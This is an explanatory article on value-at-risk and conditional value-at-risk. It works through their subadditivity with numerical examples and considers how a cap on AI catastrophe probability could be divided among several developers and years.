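# Value-at-risk and dividing a limit on AI catastrophe risk among developers and years

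## What a cap on catastrophe probability measures

A cap on catastrophe probability limits how likely an activity may be to cause a disaster of a stated size. Regulators of dangerous technologies have used such caps for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. These caps apply to one hour of flight or one year of one plant's operation, and do not limit how many hours airlines fly or how many plants run.

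A government worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, could copy this design. It might allow each developer at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and check each developer separately. Even if the checks work perfectly and every developer stays under its cap every year, the aggregate risk may not be under control. Aggregate risk is the combined risk from all developers over the whole period of concern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also distinguishes a single developer's risk from the overall level of risk, which it says "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one".

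Banks faced this problem earlier, when they had to divide risk limits among trading desks. Most of the relevant theory comes from finance and insurance, and little of it mentions AI. The first step in applying it to AI is to identify which quantity a probability cap limits.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The loss L is a random quantity equal to the harm that occurs. Harm counts as positive, so a larger L is worse. The unit may be deaths, dollars or anything else that can be added up. The tail level ε, for example 1%, is the maximum allowed probability that the loss exceeds a given limit.

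Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR(L) = min { x : P(L > x) ≤ ε }

Suppose that in a given year an AI system causes no damage with probability 95%, $10 million of damage with probability 4.2%, and $100 million of damage with probability 0.8%. If the tail level ε is 1%, the VaR is $10 million. The loss exceeds $10 million with probability 0.8%, which is within the tail level, but it exceeds any smaller amount with probability 5%, which is above the tail level.

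Now replace the $100 million outcome with one of $100 billion. The VaR is still $10 million, because the definition asks how often the loss passes a point and never how far past it the loss goes. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, calls this one of the main criticisms of the measure: a risk with a mild tail and a risk with a ruinous one can have the same VaR. (Finance texts often state a confidence level of 99% where this convention has a tail level of 1%, and Tasche counts profits as positive. Neither habit changes the results.)

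Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. In the first version of the example, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.8% with damage of $100 million and another 0.2% with damage of $10 million. The CVaR is therefore 0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $10 million, or $82 million. In the second version, the CVaR is about $80 billion.

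The phrase "worst fraction ε" needs care when the loss comes in lumps, as it does here. Someone who simply averaged all losses at or above the VaR would sweep in the whole 4.2% of $10 million cases and arrive at $24.4 million. Tasche's definition avoids this by counting only as much of the boundary lump as the fraction has room for. The distinction matters later, since the cruder average lacks the property that makes CVaR useful for dividing a limit. Two formulas give the right answer. One averages the VaR over all tail levels u from 0 to ε:

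CVaR(L) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR(L at tail level u) du

The other, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) writes with the tail level ε, turns the calculation into a minimisation over a trial amount β:

CVaR(L) = min over β of { β + E[max(L − β, 0)] / ε }

where E denotes the expected value. According to *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021), a review of the field, the minimum occurs where β equals the VaR. In the example, β = 10 gives 10 + (0.008 × 90) / 0.01 = 82, as before.

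### One rule in two notations

Engineers and operations researchers call a rule of the form "the probability of a loss above m must be at most ε" a chance constraint. A cap on catastrophe probability is one of these, with m marking the point at which a loss becomes catastrophic. It is also a limit on VaR:

P(L > m) ≤ ε if and only if VaR(L) ≤ m

To prove this, suppose first that the loss exceeds m with probability at most ε. VaR is the smallest amount for which this holds, so it is at most m. Conversely, suppose that VaR is at most m. The loss exceeds VaR with probability at most ε, so it also exceeds m with probability at most ε. With the numbers above, a limit of $20 million meets both conditions (the loss exceeds it with probability 0.8%, and VaR is $10 million), while a limit of $5 million meets neither.

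The equivalence is standard. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained optimization, derives it directly from the definition, and *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) states it in symbols for investment portfolio losses. The second paper uses "at least m" where the rule above uses "more than m". The wording makes no difference when no single amount of loss has a positive probability, but it matters for a catastrophe of one fixed size. In that case, a regulator who writes "more than m" has to set m below that size, or the rule forbids nothing.

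Neither work is about AI, but the argument holds for any kind of harm L measures. A cap on the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore a VaR limit, and it has the known defects of VaR.

### Delegating a total limit

A risk measure is a rule, written ρ, that assigns a number to each random loss. VaR and CVaR are two examples. In the late 1990s mathematicians working on finance proposed four conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called a measure that meets all four coherent. Haugh, in *Risk Measures*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, states them for losses counted as positive:

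| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A loss that is never the larger of two never gets the higher rating |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a | Adding a certain loss of a raises the rating by a |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ > 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the rating |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | A combination never rates above the sum of its parts |

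The fourth condition is the one that bears on the regulator's question. Suppose the regulator wants the combined loss from n developers to rate no higher than M. It gives each developer i a limit mᵢ and chooses the limits so that they add up to M. If ρ is subadditive and every developer complies, then

ρ(L₁ + … + Lₙ) ≤ ρ(L₁) + … + ρ(Lₙ) ≤ m₁ + … + mₙ = M

With a subadditive risk measure, a total limit of 100 could be divided into four limits of 25, and an inspector could confirm that the total holds by checking each of the four developers separately. The inspector would not need a model of how accidents at different developers depend on one another, for instance whether a technique that fails at one company would fail at the others on the same day. For AI this is a large advantage, since nobody has good data on such dependence. Haugh writes that subadditivity "allows for the decentralization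 of risk management".

Without subadditivity, the first inequality in the chain is no longer guaranteed. The total may exceed M even if every developer complies, and only a further argument about the particular risks could rule that out. VaR meets the first three conditions but is not subadditive, because it ignores a risk whose probability is below the tail level, and several such risks can together exceed that level. CVaR meets all four conditions. Tasche describes the practical difference: when the dependence between two risks is unknown, the sum of their CVaRs is still an upper bound on the CVaR of the total, whereas there is no easy general bound for VaR.

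Haugh calls subadditivity the most debated of the four properties. One objection starts from positive homogeneity, which makes the risk rating grow in proportion to the loss. A very large position may be more than proportionally dangerous, so perhaps multiplying a loss by a thousand should raise its rating more than a thousandfold. Subadditivity rules this out, because the larger loss is the sum of a thousand identical losses and so cannot rate above a thousand times the original. A regulator who wants the rating itself to penalize concentration in this way must give up subadditivity, and with it the guarantee that lets the regulator delegate. Some theorists accept this and use convex risk measures, a wider class that need not be subadditive.

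### A catastrophe of fixed size

In the simplest model of a catastrophe, a loss of K occurs with probability p, and otherwise the loss is zero. Real disasters vary in size, but the two measures differ most clearly in this case, and both have short formulas that follow from their definitions.

The loss exceeds zero with probability p. If p is at most ε, zero satisfies the definition of VaR, so the VaR is 0. If p is greater than ε, the loss exceeds every amount below K with probability greater than ε but never exceeds K, so the VaR is K.

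For CVaR, look at what fills the worst fraction ε of cases. If p is at most ε, all the catastrophes fit inside it and the rest of the space holds zeros, so the average is pK/ε. If p is greater than ε, catastrophes fill the whole fraction and the average is K. Together:

CVaR(L) = K × min(1, p/ε)

The minimisation formula agrees. For β between 0 and K, the expression equals β + p(K − β)/ε, a straight line with slope 1 − p/ε. When p is below ε the line rises and its lowest point is at β = 0, which gives pK/ε. When p is above ε the line falls, and its lowest point is at β = K, which gives K. With a tail level of 1%, the values are:

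| Probability p | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 K |
| 0.9% | 0 | 0.9 K |
| 1% | 0 | K |
| 1.1% | K | K |
| 50% | K | K |

The VaR column takes only two values, one for p below the tail level and one for p above it. A developer that runs a 0.9% chance of catastrophe every year gets the same rating as one that runs no risk, and cutting that chance to 0.1% doesn't change the rating. CVaR rises in proportion to p up to the tail level. Above that level it is also constant, so each measure gives the same value for a 1.1% risk as for a 50% risk.

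CVaR also depends on K, the number of people a catastrophe would kill. Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 1,000 deaths at a tail level of 1%. A VaR limit allows a probability of up to 1% each for a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people and one that would kill 10 million. A CVaR limit of m deaths, for m below K, requires p ≤ εm/K, where p is the catastrophe's probability and ε is the tail level. That allows a probability of up to 0.1% for the smaller catastrophe and 0.0001% for the larger.

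*CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning under uncertainty, derives that when a failure counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, a limit on CVaR acts as a chance constraint with a lower permitted probability. A regulator concerned with one developer and one fixed catastrophe could therefore get the same effect by lowering the permitted probability, ε. The choice of measure begins to matter when there are several risks to combine.

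### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All of this requires an estimate of p. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the first full statement of such a rule for AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. In their example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

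In the terms above, the severity is m and the likelihood is ε, so a risk threshold with one such pair is a chance constraint. Other industries often use several pairs at once, plotted as a curve of permitted frequency against number of deaths. This is roughly a set of chance constraints with a smaller ε for each larger m. Such a curve partly corrects VaR's insensitivity to the size of losses, because it limits the worst outcomes separately, but it is still a set of VaR limits. The cybercrime example limits an increase, so it is a rule about marginal risk, the risk an actor adds to what would exist without that actor. A limit on each addition does not limit the level from which the additions start.

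AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of caps on probability. A capability threshold specifies an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High may not be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and at Critical the requirement extends to development. OpenAI applied such a threshold in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The announcement concerned what a model might be able to do, not how likely anyone was to cause a disaster with it. That likelihood depends on how many people want to cause one,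 whether they can get access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a risk threshold refers directly to harm and lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. But they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. That incentive would be strongest near the switch in the table above, where a developer at 1.1% needs to lower its estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point for its measured risk to fall from K to zero.

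Two developers' frameworks have used the term "risk threshold" for limits defined without a probability, which can mislead anyone comparing company policies. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term for its capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which defines the term by how far a model would uniquely enable certain threat scenarios.

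Two years later, practice has changed less than the discussion around it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers still mostly decide what risk to accept using capability thresholds as a proxy for likelihood and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes existing thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". California's SB 53, as the latter paper summarises it, concerns events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That amounts to a value for the damage threshold m, but the summary gives no figure for the probability limit ε. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report a probability range together with a range of damage, but, as Ziosi and colleagues note, it also accepts qualitative scores.

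Anthropic has partly moved towards measuring risk itself, but has loosened the tie between the measurement and a limit. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and implied a pause if the company could not put them in place. The February 2026 version dropped that implication and introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess both overall and marginal risk and which Anthropic describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, recommends that developers make a strong argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with their systems, but does not define how large an increase would be significant.

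A regulator that wanted to cap p would therefore have to choose the limit and devise a way of estimating p largely from scratch. It would have even less to build on for the total. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that the criteria for judging them together are often absent or implicit.

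## Testing whether value-at-risk can be applied part by part

VaR is not subadditive in general, but it is for some kinds of loss. Two examples that differ in a single number show both outcomes.

### Two risks of losing 100

In *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss*, a short GlobalCapital teaching column for the finance industry, the economist Kevin Dowd uses two independent risks that each cause a loss of 100 with probability 4% and no loss otherwise. At a tail level ε of 5%, each risk has a VaR of 0 because its 4% chance of a loss is within the tail level, so the VaRs sum to 0.

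For the two risks together, the possible outcomes are:

- no loss, with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%
- a loss of 100, with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%
- a loss of 200, with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%

The combined loss exceeds zero with probability 7.84%, which is above the tail level, and exceeds 100 with probability 0.16%, which is below it. The combined VaR is therefore 100, although each part has a VaR of 0.

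If each probability rises to 6%, each loss is more likely than the tail level, so each VaR is 100 and the sum is 200. The probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.94² = 11.64%, and the probability of both is 0.36%, so the combined VaR is again 100, half the sum.

| Probability of each loss | VaR of each | Sum of VaRs | Probability of at least one loss | VaR of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
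| 4% | 0 | 0 | 7.84% | 100 |
| 6% | 100 | 200 | 11.64% | 100 |

VaR is a quantile, so it doesn't count losses beyond one point in the distribution. A 4% chance of losing 100 lies entirely beyond that point. Combining two such risks gives a 7.84% chance of losing at least 100, which is too large to lie entirely beyond the point, so the loss counts. In the 6% case, each loss of 100 already counts in full on its own, but the chance of losing both is only 0.36%, so the second 100 doesn't count when the risks are combined.

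For two independent risks with the same probability p, the chance of at least one loss is 2p − p², which exceeds 5% when p is above about 2.53%. From there up to p = 5%, VaR breaks subadditivity, because the combined VaR is 100 while each separate VaR is zero. Below that range, all the VaRs are zero. Between 5% and about 22.4%, the combined VaR is 100 and the separate VaRs sum to 200. Above about 22.4%, both losses occur more than 5% of the time, so the combined VaR is 200, equal to the sum.

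The failure can also occur when losses vary continuously, rather than being exactly zero or exactly 100. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two investments whose returns follow a standard normal distribution, except that each independently suffers an extra loss of 10 with probability 0.9%. At a tail level of 1%, each investment has a VaR of 3.1, up from 2.3 without the shocks. The chance of at least one shock is about 1.8%, which is above the 1% tail level, so the combined VaR is 9.8, more than the 6.2 obtained by adding the separate VaRs.

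### The case for requiring subadditivity

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) introduced the four conditions for coherence and summarized the intuition behind subadditivity as "a merger does not create extra risk". Merging here only means that one owner holds both portfolios. In any given circumstances, that owner loses the sum of what the two portfolios would have lost separately, so the harm is the same. If a rule's requirement for the total is greater than the sum of its requirements for the parts, it therefore depends on who owns what.

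Dowd describes two ways to exploit a measure without this property. A trader on an exchange can open a separate account for each risk and post less collateral, leaving the exchange without enough to cover the combined loss. A firm may also break itself up to reduce its capital requirement, the money it must hold against losses. Suppose the requirement equals VaR at a tail level of 5%. A firm that owns both 4% risks must hold 100. If it moves each risk into its own subsidiary, neither subsidiary has to hold anything, yet the chance that together they lose at least 100 is still 7.84%.

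The same arithmetic applies to a cap on probability, although none of these authors discusses AI. If each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is capped at 5%, a developer with two independent projects that each carry a 4% chance breaks the cap, while two developers with one such project each comply.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) write in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR "is not a risk measure", because subadditivity is part of everybody's concept of risk. They add that no sensible set of axioms could allow violations of it. Banks and their regulators nevertheless went on using VaR for years. This was partly justified, because VaR is subadditive for many of the losses that banks face.

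### Where value-at-risk passes the test

In the simplest case, the loss is normally distributed and its VaR is μ + zσ, where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and z depends only on the tail level. Averages add up exactly, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. The combined VaR therefore cannot exceed the sum of the separate VaRs as long as z is not negative, which means a tail level of 50% or less. For example, two independent losses with average 0 and standard deviation 10 each have a VaR of about 16.4 at a tail level of 5%. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 14.1 and a VaR of about 23.3, well below the 32.9 that comes from adding the two VaRs.

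The argument extends to all elliptical distributions, a family whose curves of equal probability density are ellipses. Within this family, a sum of losses has the same shape as its parts and differs only in position and spread, so the formula still works. But elliptical distributions are symmetric about their centre, so a regulator who used one to describe AI harms would have to assume that a windfall as large as the catastrophe was just as likely.

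Financial losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and Daníelsson and colleagues examine whether VaR still works for them. They study tails that follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss above x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. The average loss is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when it is below 1. Their main theorem covers two losses, possibly dependent, that jointly have power-law tails with an index above 1 and do not become exactly proportional to each other in the extremes. For such losses, VaR is subadditive at sufficiently small tail levels.

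A calculation for two independent losses shows why the boundary is at a tail index of 1. If each loss exceeds x with probability x^(−α), where α is the tail index, its VaR at tail level ε is ε^(−1/α). When the total is very large, one of the two losses has almost always caused it alone, so the total exceeds a large x with probability of about 2x^(−α). Setting that equal to ε gives a combined VaR of about 2^(1/α) × ε^(−1/α), while the separate VaRs add up to 2 × ε^(−1/α). The combined VaR is lower than this sum exactly when 2^(1/α) is less than 2, which requires α above 1. For example, at a tail level of 1% and an index of 2, each VaR is 10, so the separate VaRs add up to 20, while the combined VaR is about 14.

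"Sufficiently small" might mean smaller than anyone uses, so the same authors tested the result by simulation. They drew pairs of returns from Student-t distributions, bell-shaped curves with power-law tails, and set the tail index at 1, 2, 3 or 4. They made the two returns either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.5. For each setting they generated 10 million samples, read the VaRs directly off each sample, and counted how often the combined VaR exceeded the sum. At a tail level of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the shares of samples that violated subadditivity were:

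| Tail index | 300 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 8.4% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0% |

For an index above 1, violations become rarer as the sample grows, as the theorem predicts, but they return at more extreme tail levels. With 10,000 observations, an index of 3 and a tail level of 0.03%, violations occurred in 4.6% of samples, because the estimate then depends on only a few of the largest losses and is mostly noise. Daníelsson and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting a power-law curve through more of the tail. In one setting with 1,000 uncorrelated observations and an index of 2, this cut the number of violations from 926 to 4 in 100,000 samples.

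They also examined 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks over 5,000 trading days. At a tail level of 1% they found no violations. At 0.1% they found 410 when they read VaR directly from the data, and 59 or 89 with the fitted curve, depending on how much of the tail they used. An earlier version of the paper, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, concludes that nobody needs to replace VaR with a more complicated measure just to gain coherence, and the evidence for stocks supports that conclusion.

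### Where it fails

*In Praise of Value at Risk*, a column for insurance mathematicians in *Actuarial Review*, lists three kinds of failure from a textbook by McNeil, Embrechts and Frey: unusual forms of dependence between losses, very heavy tails, and very lopsided losses.

Dependence alone can cause a failure, whatever the individual losses look like. Suppose that there are 100 equally likely years, that each of two risks causes losses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in its four bad years, and that it causes none in the rest. At a tail level of 3%, each VaR is 10, since only three years are worse than that. The sum is 20. The combined VaR depends on how the bad years line up:

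| First loss | Second loss, in step | Total | Second loss, crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

When the losses rise and fall together, three years have a total above 20, so the combined VaR is 20 and equals the sum. When the largest loss of one risk is paired with the smallest bad loss of the other, four years have a total of 50, and the combined VaR is 50. This crossed arrangement never puts two large losses in the same year, so as many years as possible exceed the sum. Actuarial Review explains that such an arrangement can break subadditivity for almost any two losses at any chosen tail level, but it has to be tailored to that level. The column calls this case "a circus trick", instructive but seldom dangerous. In the table, at a tail level of 1%, the VaRs are 30 each and the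 VaR of the crossed total is only 50, below their sum of 60.

Two recent theorems suggest that the trick is less unusual than it sounds. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (Imamura and Kato, 2025) proves that, for losses with finite averages, VaR is subadditive at every tail level if and only if the losses are comonotonic, meaning that they always rise and fall together. Any other pair of losses violates subadditivity at some tail level. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) removes the assumption of finite averages for losses that cannot be negative, the kind that matters for harm. Suppose two risks each have a 4% chance of losing 100, and the chance that both strike together is 3%. The chance of at least one loss is then exactly 5%, so at a tail level of 5% all the VaRs are zero and subadditivity holds. At 4.5%, the separate VaRs are still zero but the combined VaR is 100.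 Subadditivity holds at every tail level only if the two risks always strike together, and in that case holding both offers no diversification.

The theorems rule out a guarantee for VaR that holds at every tail level. But a regulator who has fixed one tail level can ignore failures at the others, so the theorems do not rule out VaR in every application.

With very heavy tails the failure is much larger. If the tail index is 1/2, the calculation for two independent losses gives a VaR of 10,000 for each at a tail level of 1% and about 40,000 for the combination, twice the sum. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) identifies a class of independent, identically distributed losses for which the combined VaR is at least the sum at every tail level. Mohammed points out that a genuine violation at all levels requires an infinite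 average, but an infinite average does not guarantee one. He constructs pairs of losses with infinite averages for which VaR is subadditive over part of the range.

Actuarial Review warns about very lopsided losses, which are usually zero and occasionally enormous. The standard example is a loan that is either repaid or defaults, and Frey and McNeil (2002) show value-at-risk failing in a realistic portfolio of credit risks.

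### Which case a rare AI catastrophe resembles

A rare AI catastrophe is like the defaulting loans, because it causes no loss in almost every year and a loss of about K in a very bad year. Daníelsson and colleagues defend VaR in their 2005 paper, but they make an exception for assets with this pattern, such as currencies that hold a fixed exchange rate until a sudden devaluation, and risky bonds that either pay a steady income or default. For such assets, they write, violations are "likely to be a matter of serious concern". They describe these losses as having extremely fat tails, which is not quite right if the size of the loss is fixed, because a loss that never exceeds K has a finite average. Their theorem still does not cover such a loss, because its tail stops at K and does not follow a power law.

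They also simulated this case, giving each of two investments a 0.5% chance of a sudden loss of about 10, independently of the other, so the chance of at least one such loss was just under 1%. With a million observations per sample, VaR violated subadditivity in 43.8% of samples at a tail level of 1%, and in none at 5%. With 1,000 observations per sample, the share at 1% was 25%, so more data did not reduce the violations as it had with the Student-t distributions.

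The contrast between 1% and 5% suggests an obvious defence of VaR, choosing a better tail level. He, Kou and Peng (2022) make this defence in *Risk Measures: Robustness, Elicitability, and Backtesting*, in response to a bond example from Artzner and colleagues. In that example, a portfolio spread over many bonds has a higher VaR at a 5% tail level than one concentrated in a single bond, which seems perverse. They reply that at 1%, the spread portfolio has a VaR of 20,800 and the concentrated one 1,000,000. Similarly, at a tail level of 3%, each of the two 4% risks has a VaR of 100 and so does their combination, so subadditivity holds.

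Hofert and McNeil (2015) show the limits of this defence in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables*. For a fixed portfolio of losses that either happen or do not, VaR is subadditive at sufficiently small tail levels, but for any given tail level someone can construct a portfolio that violates subadditivity. An analyst who starts with a fixed portfolio can therefore find a tail level that works, but a regulator has to announce the tail level before the developers adjust their risks to it.

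VaR is a bad fit for AI caps because developers who adjust their risk to obey the cap move into the range where VaR stops being subadditive. The argument for this is deduced from the definitions and does not appear in the finance papers. Every developer that complies with the cap has a VaR of 0, so these VaRs sum to 0 however many developers there are. But the combined VaR is 0 only if the chance of at least one catastrophe among all of them is at most ε, which checking each developer separately does not establish. Lowering ε to 0.1% does not solve the problem, because each developer can then comply with a 0.09% chance of catastrophe.

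Applying value-at-risk part by part may work better for some AI harms, such as fraud and service failures. These come in many sizes, and if their losses followed a power law with an index above 1, the theorem about small tail levels would apply. Researchers could check the index against records of past losses, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes of the size these caps address.

### Whether to require subadditivity at all

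Several authors argue that the axiom is at fault. Their most basic objection is that diversification does not always reduce risk. When losses have infinite averages, spreading them out can make the total more dangerous, and a measure that rates the combination above the sum of its parts is then correct. Actuarial Review borrows an example from Glyn Holton, in which a person must drink from one of several wells, knowing that one is poisoned, and does not become safer by mixing water from all of them. CVaR doesn't help here, because it is undefined when the average loss is infinite. The objection is sound about the nature of risk, but if two harms together are worse than the sum of their ratings, a regulator who adds up the ratings will still understate the total.

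A different defence is that regulators need a robust measure, one that changes little when the data or the assumed model changes slightly. Heyde, Kou and Peng (2007), in *What Is a Good Risk Measure*, distinguish measures that a firm uses for its own management from measures that a regulator imposes on everyone. They argue that the second kind must be robust, or different firms will get different treatment for the same risk. *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (Kou, Peng and Heyde, 2013) shows that any coherent measure that is calculated from data and depends only on the distribution of losses gives the largest weights to the largest observations, so a single false record can distort it without limit. The choice of model also matters. Across four plausible distributions with the same average and variance, at a tail level of 0.4%, CVaR varied by 1.44 and the median of the worst cases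 by only 0.75.

They propose requiring subadditivity only for losses that always rise and fall together. VaR satisfies this weaker axiom, and so does VaR calculated under several scenarios, the method that international banking rules then used. They favour median shortfall, the median loss in the worst fraction ε of cases, which equals VaR at tail level ε/2.

A regulator that delegates limits wants the sum of the parts' risks to be an upper bound on the total. The weaker axiom guarantees this only when the parts rise and fall together, which no one can assume of AI accidents. Median shortfall fails in the same way at a different threshold. At ε = 5% it equals the VaR at 2.5%, so two independent risks with a 2.4% chance of losing 100 each have a median shortfall of 0, but together they have one of 100.

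Whether VaR or CVaR is more robust depends on what is uncertain. If a regulator underestimates the size of a catastrophe by a factor of ten, CVaR is too low by a factor of ten, while a VaR of zero stays at zero, but only because it didn't reflect the catastrophe in the first place. CVaR is more robust when the probability is uncertain. With a loss of 100 and a tail level of 5%, raising the estimated probability from 4.9% to 5.1% moves CVaR from 98 to 100 and VaR from 0 to 100. For AI, sensitivity to the probability is more troubling than sensitivity to the size of the loss, because the probability is a matter of judgement.

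A third objection to the phrase about mergers is based on limited liability. A company's owners can lose no more than what the company holds. Kou and colleagues, following earlier work by Dhaene and others, point out that a firm can therefore place a dangerous business in a subsidiary and let the subsidiary go bankrupt. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 because of losses at its Singapore unit. They argue that if the unit had been a separate institution, it could have gone bankrupt without bringing down the whole bank. On this view, a merger can add risk, and a break-up may be desirable. He, Kou and Peng add that subadditive rules give firms a reason to merge, which may produce firms that are too big to fail.

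Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2008), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, make the point precise with shortfall, the part of a loss that exceeds a firm's capital and therefore falls on others. If two firms each hold 50 in capital and each lose 80, outsiders bear 30 from each, or 60 in total. That total stays at 60 if the firms merge and keep their combined capital of 100, but it rises to 90 if a subadditive rule lets the merged firm hold only 70. They propose an additional "regulator's condition" to limit this effect, and find that VaR at a suitable level satisfies it at the lowest cost. They also find that a coherent measure, tail value-at-risk (the insurers' name for CVaR), is the best choice within a broad class of subadditive measures.

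Limited liability determines who pays for a loss but does not reduce it. A separate Singapore company would have protected the rest of Barings, but that company's creditors would have borne what it could not pay. That difference is decisive for a bank's owners. But the loss L that a regulator of AI wants to limit is the harm to everyone, and deaths would not be confined to a subsidiary that went bankrupt. The shortfall argument addresses the public interest more directly, but it concerns how much capital a merged firm may release, and a cap on catastrophe probability releases no capital.

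Mergers can also change the losses. *Bigger is not Always Safer* argues that a bank merger can increase payouts from deposit insurance and spread failure through loans between banks, and concludes that regulators should reject the subadditivity axiom. Two AI developers that merged might also become more or less careful. But subadditivity relates the risk of two given losses to the risk of their sum, and does not cover changes that a merger makes to those losses. A regulator would have to estimate the new losses whichever risk measure it used.

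The remaining objections concern how useful the upper bound is. He, Kou and Peng note that it can be far too loose. A trader who holds one option and has sold a similar one may be unable to lose more than $5 on the pair, while the separate margin requirements total about $20. The gap arises because gains on one position offset losses on the other, whereas one developer's catastrophe does not offset another's. They also note that a regulator has only estimates, and the sum of CVaR estimates may fall below the true total if the underlying models are wrong. This is a serious limitation for AI, where the estimates are poor. With VaR, however, the sum can fall below the total even when every estimate is exact.

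## Dividing a cap among developers

A regulator who checks developers one by one needs to know how far the total can drift from the parts. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year, and let P be the probability that at least one developer does. Then, however the developers' failures relate to one another,

max pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower bound holds because any year with a catastrophe at the riskiest developer is a catastrophic year. The upper bound is the union bound. If we count each developer's bad years among 1,000 equally likely years and add up the counts, the total includes every catastrophic year at least once, and it counts a year three times if three developers fail in it. The total therefore cannot be smaller than the number of catastrophic years. These bounds are not specific to AI, and the numbers below follow from the same elementary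 probability.

### Ten developers under a 1% cap

Suppose ten developers each run a 0.9% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, under a cap of 1% per developer. All of them comply, and each causes a catastrophe in 9 of 1,000 years. If all ten fail in the same 9 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.9%. If no two ever fail in the same year, 90 of the 1,000 years have a catastrophe and the chance is 9%. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%.

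A regulator who wanted a total risk of 1% could thus end up with nine times as much, and inspecting any one developer would not reveal it. Independent failures come close to this worst case, because two developers seldom fail in the same year when each probability is small.

The total risk also depends on the number of developers, which a per-developer cap does not limit. With n independent developers at exactly 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6% for 10 developers, 39.5% for 50 and 49.5% for 68, and it passes 50% at 69. If no two developers ever caused a catastrophe in the same year, it would pass 50% at 51. Far fewer than 69 companies are now at the frontier, but a cap that also covered firms modifying openly released models could apply to that many.

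### Adding the tail levels

A total limit can still be divided safely if the regulator divides the tail level as well. Suppose that each developer's loss Lᵢ exceeds its own limit mᵢ with probability at most εᵢ. Then

P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > m₁ + … + mₙ) ≤ ε₁ + … + εₙ

If every developer's loss stays within its own limit, the total stays within the sum of the limits. So the total can exceed that sum only if at least one developer's loss exceeds its limit. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the εᵢ.

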